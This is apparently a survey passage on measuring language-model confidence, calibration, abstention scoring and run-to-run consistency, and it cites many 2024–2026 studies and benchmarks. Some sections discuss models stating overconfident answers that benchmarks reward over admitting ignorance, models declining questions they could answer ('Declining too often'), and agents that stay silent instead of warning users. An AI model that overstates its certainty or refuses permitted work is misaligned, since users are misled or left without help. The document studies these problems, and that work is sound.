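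Some probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model answers, and others read them at the end of the answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes probes trained to predict semantic entropy, which require no answer key for training and no repeated sampling in later use. Like semantic entropy itself, they presumably miss errors that a model repeats every time. All probes require access to the model's internals, which outside users of most commercial models don't have, and each model needs its own probe.

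Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied why a model's stated confidence predicts its errors less well than a probe does. They used small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) from three families and had them answer each question 50 times to find the true success rate. They then fitted one linear probe to predict that rate and another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chances. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in success rate on test questions, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the two probes' weights lay in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer of the network (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

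That number needs careful interpretation, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets. But the two predictions can be related even if their weights are perpendicular, because the activations those weights multiply can rise and fall together. When Miao and Ungar instead compared average activations for high and low values of each quantity, the similarity reached +0.26.

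When the prompt asked the model to rate its chances and then to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the name seems premature because they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reasoning text therefore cannot have caused the drop, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

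They also used the internal signal to adjust the stated confidence. For each question, they added a vector to the activations that pushed the stated confidence towards the success rate predicted by the accuracy probe. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Anyone able to do this could read the probe's prediction directly, so the practical gain is small. The experiment is more useful as evidence that these models carry information about their likely errors that their stated confidence omits. Whether the same is true of much larger models is unknown.

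### Tests of stated confidence in 2026

Since most users can see only stated confidence, most recent tests measure that. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions, kept private so that models could not have trained on them. It has 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recall of specific words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models, counting GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort as three models, answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer was right. One human volunteer took the same test once, with internet access and a minute per question.

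Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. Both models had a Brier score of 0.103, so that ranking depends on digits beyond the third decimal place if it is based on the Brier score. But Opus 4.6 reached the same score with more wrong answers. To allow for accuracy, the last column below gives the percentage by which each model's Brier score improves on the score it would get by always stating a confidence equal to its own accuracy.

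| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Improvement on constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 28% |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 44% |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −48% |

The headline claim is therefore better supported than the tie suggests. The volunteer was less accurate than any of the top models but had the most informative confidence by this measure, though one person is a weak basis for comparison. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%. A recent release date did not guarantee a good score either, since Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested.

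On the "unknowable" questions, models mostly stated 25% confidence, as they should for a blind guess among four options, but the better models were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count this as underconfidence, but it may equally mean that some answers could be guessed from the options.

Michael and colleagues studied how calibration changes with question difficulty. Across six sets of questions, 11 models from 2024 and 2025 had an average stated confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. They were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles, where accuracy was 58.6%, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Because those sets also differ in many other ways, the researchers built LifeEval, a set in which little besides difficulty varies.

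A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and current age, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability of this, so the evaluator can compare the model's confidence with a known probability rather than a single right-or-wrong outcome. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the actual probability was 92.0%.

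Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. A model can show it without being especially bold on hard questions. If it states 60% for everything, it will be overconfident wherever its true chance of being right is below 60% and underconfident wherever it is above. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The average was 0.73 for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models, whose ECE was also much lower (0.037 against 0.150). However, life expectancy is an unusually regular subject, and the models may have seen the tables in training.

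The reasoning models' good result did not hold for a newer model on a much harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each a probability and worked on them for about three weeks. After the researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found nine, or 10.3%.

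The model's ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Its probabilities were more useful for ranking the conjectures. It solved four of the 17 conjectures with a probability of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. AUROC was 0.714, although with only nine successes the true value could easily be 0.1 higher or lower. Khaitan and colleagues observed that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a nearly finished proof.

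The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence. If its estimates are noisy, a list of problems with high estimates will contain many that it happened to overrate, even if its errors would cancel over all problems. The test also has no problems with stated probabilities below 50%, so it cannot show whether the model recognises problems it cannot solve.

On more ordinary work, the newest models differ in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) asked six of them 41 questions about a set of financial documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers counted as right. Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. When it stated at least 90%, its confidence averaged 94.5%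 and 94.8% of its answers were right. But of the 20 answers to which it gave 80% to 89% confidence, only 65% were right.

These gaps are upper estimates at best, because the automatic marking rejected some correct answers for their form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Sánchez, who works for an AI company, rescored the harder version of the test, in which irrelevant documents surrounded the relevant ones, and the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80 or more fell from 72% to about 50%.

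### Training models to state better confidence

Developers can also make calibration part of a model's training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each question, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Usually only a right answer earns a reward. Finlay and colleagues found that this training did not improve the confidence estimates of a model with 30 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 75.1% to 83.3%, but ECE worsened from 0.137 to 0.162, and AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.528, close to chance. OpenAI had reported a change in the same direction for GPT-4.

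The CALIBER method has the model state its confidence twice, before and after reasoning, and scores each figure by squared error against a different target. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so the target is the fraction of its sampled answers to that question that are correct. If four of eight sampled answers are correct, the target is 0.5 for all eight. After reasoning, the target is 1 if that particular answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

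With CALIBER, ECE on the mathematics problems was 0.022 for the 30-billion-parameter model and 0.028 for a smaller model, down from 0.208. AUROC was about 0.80 for both. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary training, by 1.6 percentage points for the larger model and 0.9 for the smaller. A simpler method that asks for confidence only before the answer gave the larger model a similar ECE of 0.023, but an AUROC of only 0.508, so the model had learned to do little more than state its average accuracy. The mathematics results are somewhat too favourable for every method, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report.

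Results on unfamiliar questions were weaker. The models answered only about 5% of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, and their ECE after CALIBER was still 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger one. Matching the targets to the two stages did help, since ECE on SimpleQA rose to 0.529 and 0.536 when Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets.

Wang and colleagues suggest that such training falls short because a model learns only from the confidences it outputs during training. If it almost never outputs 0.3, it gets almost no feedback on when 0.3 would be right, so it keeps switching between a few high values. They trained one model with a reward based on the Brier score and compared its results on two sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

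Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model imitates examples covering the whole range of confidence. Each example's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that answer, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, a right answer gets 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. Adding this stage to the Brier-based training reduced average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other, unfamiliar kinds of question. On the unfamiliar questions, the remaining average gap of 18 points between confidence and accuracy is still too large for a user to take the stated number literally.

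### Does the confidence depend on the answer?

A confidence estimate can do well on all the usual metrics even if it doesn't depend on the answer it is attached to. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) show this with a simulation in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 1, and each question gets ten answers. A predictor that uses only the question's difficulty gives all ten answers the same confidence. It has an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, but it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

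Xia and colleagues therefore propose three further tests. None needs an answer key, although a language model has to judge which answers mean the same:

- **Robustness** checks that confidence stays the same when the instructions change in wording only. The evaluator tries ten versions of the instructions, keeps those that lead to equivalent answers, and takes the standard deviation of the confidences. The score is 1 minus the average of this figure over all questions.
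- **Stability** applies the same formula to equivalent answers sampled with one fixed prompt. It uses the largest group of answers that share a meaning.
- **Sensitivity** checks that confidence changes when the meaning of the answer does. The evaluator takes the average difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups, subtracts the average difference within the largest group, and ignores the sign of the result.

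Suppose a model answers "1912" twice, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and "1915" once, with a confidence of 0.4. The standard deviation for "1912" is 0.1, so stability is 0.9. The average difference in confidence between the groups is 0.4. Within the "1912" group it is 0.1, because the formula also compares each answer with itself. Sensitivity is therefore 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of obtaining confidence on 11 models, the best known of which was GPT-4o. Nearly all scored above 0.9 on robustness and stability, and nearly all did badly on sensitivity. These are the averages for five of them on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

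| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The probe at the end of the question is the real counterpart of the simulation's predictor. It reads the network before the model answers, so its confidence cannot change with the answer, yet it has the lowest ECE of the five methods and a high AUROC. Stated confidence comes after the answer but hardly changes with it, and has the worst ECE and AUROC of the five.

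High robustness and stability mean little on their own, since a method that always reports the same confidence scores a perfect 1 on both. Sensitivity measures only the size of the difference, not its sign, so raising confidence in a wrong answer improves the score as much as lowering it does. Good estimates can also score badly. If two answers are equally likely to be right, an ideal method gives both 0.5 and scores zero. To tell useful changes in confidence from harmful ones, an evaluator would have to check whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question, which requires the answer key that these tests were designed to avoid.

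## Scores that give credit for declining to answer

A confidence estimate prevents errors only if a person or the model acts on it. The model can do this by abstaining when its confidence is low, but plain accuracy gives no credit for abstaining.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns 0. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that guessing therefore beats abstaining on such a question even for a model that knows nothing.

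*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, uses this incentive to explain why models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a large body of text, leads to errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but developers judge models by benchmarks that give no credit for this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its marking scheme may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer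 that contains false statements.

The incentive to guess follows from arithmetic, but how much it contributes to hallucinations has to be measured. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) offers some evidence, reporting that training that rewards only right answers often makes models give more wrong answers on other kinds of question. Benchmarks affect models less directly, through developers' decisions about how to train a model and which version to release.

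### A penalty tied to a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the prompt and setting the penalty for errors to match. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering scores better on average than declining only above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper lists 2 points at 0.75, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) With a threshold of 0, the score is plain accuracy.

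Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers them all, while Model B declines 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Score at t = 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | −60 | 20 |
| Score at t = 0.9 | −300 | −40 |

Model A has higher accuracy, but Model B scores higher at all three thresholds. A gives 10 more right answers than B and 30 more wrong ones, which is equivalent to making 40 extra guesses and getting 25% of them right. A therefore scores higher than B only when the threshold is below 0.25. At a threshold of 0.9, both models score below 0, the score a model would get by declining every question.

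Many school examinations and earlier tests of hallucination have penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues differ in wanting the threshold stated in the prompt. A hidden penalty favours either cautious or bold models, depending on its size, whereas a single model can adapt to a stated threshold and be the best at every level. They also want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, since a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the leaderboards that reward guessing.

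### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The proposal works only if models adjust their behaviour to the threshold, and so far they do this poorly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises a case study from the 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' work. Four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

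Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even less adjustment in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They told models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, that they would lose points for a wrong answer, with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 99%, yet the models almost never abstained. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

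The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. The models' overconfidence limits how much such a rule can help, and none scored above zero, so declining every question would still have been better. GPT-5 nano came closest, moving from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Its average stated confidence was only 51%, so the rule probably discarded nearly all its answers.

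Moon tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) with Kalai and colleagues' wording. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points, when the rate should have risen or stayed the same. One version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, for example declining at one threshold but answering at a stricter one. The threshold still barely affected the models' decisions when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare that number with the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to the threshold when given the probability, but on ordinary questions it hardly changed how often they declined.

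### Risk-coverage and accuracy-rejection curves

An evaluator who has a confidence for every answer can avoid choosing one threshold by plotting the results for all of them. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines the two quantities needed. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw a risk-coverage curve, the evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, then finds the error rate $R_i$ among the top $i$ answers for every $i$ from 1 to $N$. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of these rates, and lower is better:

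$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

Suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates for the first one, two, three, four and five answers are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and AURC is their average, about 0.197. Putting both errors last would give 0.13, and a random order would average 0.40, the overall error rate. Princeton University's agent test converts AURC to a scale where the ideal order scores 1 and a random one scores 0. On that scale, the five answers would score about 0.75.

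The accuracy-rejection curve is the mirror image. It plots the share of answers rejected against the accuracy of those that remain, so its area is 1 minus AURC, or about 0.803 here. (PredictaBoard uses such curves to judge confidence estimates made before the model answers.)

Models A and B each have only one point on a risk-coverage graph. A has 100% coverage and 40% risk, and B has 60% coverage and 17% risk. If rejecting A's 40 least confident answers would leave 50 right and 10 wrong, a user could match B's coverage and risk with A and still have the option of more answers. Only A's full curve can show whether A's confidence separates right from wrong answers that well.

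The area under either curve depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the ranking. For a model that is right on 5% of a large set of questions, even a perfect ranking gives an accuracy-rejection area of only about 0.20. AURC also gives great weight to errors in the most confident answers. Among 100 answers, an error in the most confident one adds about 500 times as much as an error in the least confident. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the number of errors by the total number of questions instead of the number answered, so that the weight of an error declines evenly down the ranking.

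### AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without search tools. Another model marks each answer as correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$), and the main score is

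$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so this is the penalty rule with a threshold of 0.5. Models A and B would score 20 and 40. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, $i/(p+i+a)$, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. This rate would be 100% for A and 20% for B.

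When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score, 4.8. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues note. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort was more accurate than Claude (39% against 36%), but its hallucination rate was 81%, so its score was negative.

Scores are now much higher, even though a revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference means it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. With the same answers and a threshold of 0.9, it would score about −29.

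Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%, and its name suggests a very small model of 1.7 billion parameters. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still achieve a low rate by declining almost all the others, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

AA-Omniscience does not follow Kalai and colleagues' advice to state the threshold. Its prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells models to admit when they don't know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This could reasonably be read as an instruction to answer only when nearly certain. A model that did so would score lower than one that answers whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

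### Choosing the threshold

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but argue that this matters less when the prompt includes the threshold, because every model is then given the same rule. An evaluator can also report scores at several thresholds and note where the ranking changes. For Models A and B, it changes at 0.25.

Another option is to average over all thresholds. This is easier on an equivalent scale that Kalai and colleagues adopted in 2026, where a right answer earns 1, an abstention $t$ and a wrong answer 0. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence $c$ is above $t$. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, a question it can answer correctly earns $c + (1-c^2)/2$, and one it would get wrong earns $(1-c^2)/2$. Over a whole test, the average works out as

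$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{accuracy} - \text{Brier score})$$

The model in the earlier calibration example, with an accuracy of 0.65 and a Brier score of 0.230, would earn 0.71. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trains models on essentially the same combination of correctness and Brier score, which amounts to preparing them for a threshold they don't know in advance. Averaging still involves an arbitrary choice, because it treats all thresholds as equally important, while a hospital might care only about those above 0.9.

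### Errors with different costs

A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong answer to a practice algebra problem, but a fixed penalty treats them alike. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each of 15,000 questions its own error cost $L$. They had language models compare questions in groups of four and pick those where failure would have the most and least serious consequences, then converted the choices into costs. Half the questions have no proper answer, for example because they rest on a false premise, and refusing those earns a point. Refusing an answerable question costs $C_R$, since the user must look for help elsewhere. For an answerable question, answering pays when

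$$p \ge \frac{L - C_R}{1 + L}$$

With an error penalty of 9 and no penalty for refusing, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.9. A refusal penalty of 2, the main setting in the study, lowers this threshold to 0.7. If the error penalty is also 2, the threshold falls to 0, so the model should always answer.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with extended reasoning switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, at 75%, against 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini had the highest overall score (0.823 against 0.730), because it avoided more of the serious errors and refused 92% of the questions that called for refusal, compared with 62% for Sol. The overall score therefore reflects both sensitivity to the seriousness of errors and the ability to recognise questions that have no answer. Switching reasoning on in four models produced more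 correct answers but fewer proper refusals, raising the overall score for some and lowering it for others.

### Declining too often

A heavy penalty can also make a model decline too often. At a threshold of 0.9, declining a question that the model would certainly get right gives up 1 point, while a wrong answer loses 9. Some models are cautious even without a stated penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that GPT-4o, an older model, was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. That is too cautious for a user who benefits from any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

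The wording of the prompt can affect abstention much more than the penalty does. When Moon added a line telling the small models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", average abstention at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed average abstention by less than one percentage point. At 0.5, the models answered 7% of the questions and earned about 5 points per 100 questions. An outside threshold on P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, led to 46% being answered and earned about 18 points. The outside threshold had an advantage in this comparison, because Moon used the correct answers to the test questions to convert P(True) into a realistic probability. When the conversion was based on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, the outside threshold scored worse at 0.75 than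 declining every question would have.

Training did not reliably solve the problem either. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.75, where it answered only 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to more than 90%. The same training worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at 0.75.

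Evaluators can detect excessive caution by including questions that a model should answer alongside those it should decline. AbstentionBench, a test built around unanswerable questions, reports recall and precision, which *TIAR* (2026) also uses. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were warranted. A model that declines everything has perfect recall but poor precision if many of the questions are answerable.

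*AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an AI agent should carry out with tasks it should decline, and gives full credit only when the agent handles both correctly. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it took no harmful action but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. The benchmark counts this as failure because the user has nothing to act on. Counting it as success would raise Kimi K2.5's paired score by 24.1 percentage points.

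## Consistency across repeated runs

Most of the scores described so far use one run of each question. On a second run, the model may give a different answer or decline a question it answered the first time. To measure this variation, evaluators repeat the same input several times and compare the outcomes. For agents, they also compare the actions and the cost.

### Why outputs vary when the input does not

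Outputs vary mainly because the software draws each token at random, but some variation remains at a temperature of zero. When Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times at that setting, the most common completion appeared only 78 times.

The remaining variation begins with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Thinking Machines showed that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data on a graphics processor gives identical results every time. This rules out the explanation many engineers had assumed, that the order of addition varies because the processor's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

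The order in which numbers are added changes with the load on the server. When there are many requests, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself, but when there are few, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each row among several cores and combines the partial sums. The resulting rounding differences can change which token is chosen only where two tokens are almost equally likely, but a long output usually contains such a point.

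Many tests cannot eliminate random sampling. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but the reasoning models they tested offer no such setting. As a result, only the reasoning models' consistency scores include variation from ordinary sampling.

Agents have further sources of variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of work on a computer desktop. For three small models, the researchers set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, and fixed the order of addition. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Always picking the most likely token makes a model's behavior more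 consistent, but that can include making the same mistake in every run.

The runs still differed after this change. The Qwen model succeeded in 29.3% of single runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 16.6% of tasks. The two figures would have been equal if each task had ended the same way in every run. The remaining variation probably came from the desktop, since a window that opens a moment later changes the screenshot the model receives.

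Vague instructions may also cause inconsistency, because an agent may interpret them differently each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what the automatic marking would check. GPT-5 then completed 57.6% of tasks in all three runs, up from 45.4%. Its success rate in single runs rose almost as much, from 57.6% to 68.1%, so most of the gain came from doing the tasks better rather than more consistently.

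### Pass@k and pass^k

Two measures with similar names summarise repeated runs in opposite ways. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent that completes a task 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs (pass@8), but it will succeed in all eight (pass^8) only 43% of the time. For a task it completes half the time, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%.

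Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit Chen and colleagues with the standard estimate of pass@k, and Yao and colleagues with pass^k and its estimate. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of $k$ recorded runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 groups of eight, and nine of them exclude the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 0.20. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the eighth power would give 0.43, but that method overestimates pass^8 on average, because a lucky sample raises the result more than an unlucky one lowers it. The unbiased estimate is still very noisy, since it would have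 been 1 instead of 0.20 if the one failed run had succeeded.

Average accuracy alone does not determine pass^k. System A from the expense office always gets the same 80% of claims right, so its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 80%. If System B has an independent 80% chance of getting each claim right on every run, its pass@8 is nearly 100% and its pass^8 is 17%. An agent with 90% average accuracy has a pass^8 of at least 43%, and it is at that minimum only if every task is equally hard for it.

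Real agents lie between these extremes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks (pass@10) and all ten times on about 36% (pass^10), so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly 42%.

A model's overall score can stay steady even when its results on individual tasks change between runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, repeated its whole evaluation of the model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet of 32 combinations of task and simulated user, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 changed from run to run. Changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the total.

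Repeating runs makes an average more precise only up to a point. Suppose an evaluator runs each of $M$ randomly chosen tasks $N$ times to estimate the average success rate on all tasks of that kind. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{N}\right)$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, which extra runs do not reduce. In one of their examples, an agent has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of tasks and an 80% chance on the rest. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points with one run per task and 3.2 with five. Reducing it below 2.6 would require more tasks, however many runs each task gets.

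### The outcome-consistency formula and its correction

Pass^k rewards success as well as agreement. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of agreement alone, on which an agent that always fails a task counts as being as consistent as one that always succeeds. They ran each task five times. If $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure), their preprint of February 2026 scored each task as

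$$C = 1 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

and averaged the scores over all tasks. (A tiny constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero when all runs agree.)

The formula fails because the success rate of a yes-or-no outcome determines its variance. With $K$ runs, the sample variance is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ times $K/(K-1)$. For five runs, the fraction is 1.25 whenever any of them disagree, giving a score of −0.25, which is raised to 0 according to Princeton University's methodology page. If all runs agree, the variance is 0 and the score is 1. The average over tasks was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. That share is reasonable to report, but it does not distinguish four successes in five from three.

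Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) uses

$$C = (2\hat p-1)^2 = 1-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{0.25}$$

The new denominator, 0.25, is the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. Three successes in five runs now score 0.04, and four score 0.36.

| Successes in five runs | Preprint | ICML version | Based on pairs of runs |
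|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

The corrected score still depends on accuracy, although the preprint describes its measures as independent of accuracy. If average accuracy is $A$, average consistency is at least $(2A-1)^2$. An agent with 95% accuracy must therefore score at least 0.81, while one with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. System B, which has an independent 80% chance of being right on each claim, would score 0.36 even though its errors are random.

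An evaluator can remove this advantage by rescaling the score so that the minimum becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1. The rescaled score equals the variance of the success rates across tasks, divided by $A(1-A)$. System A would score 1 and System B would score 0.

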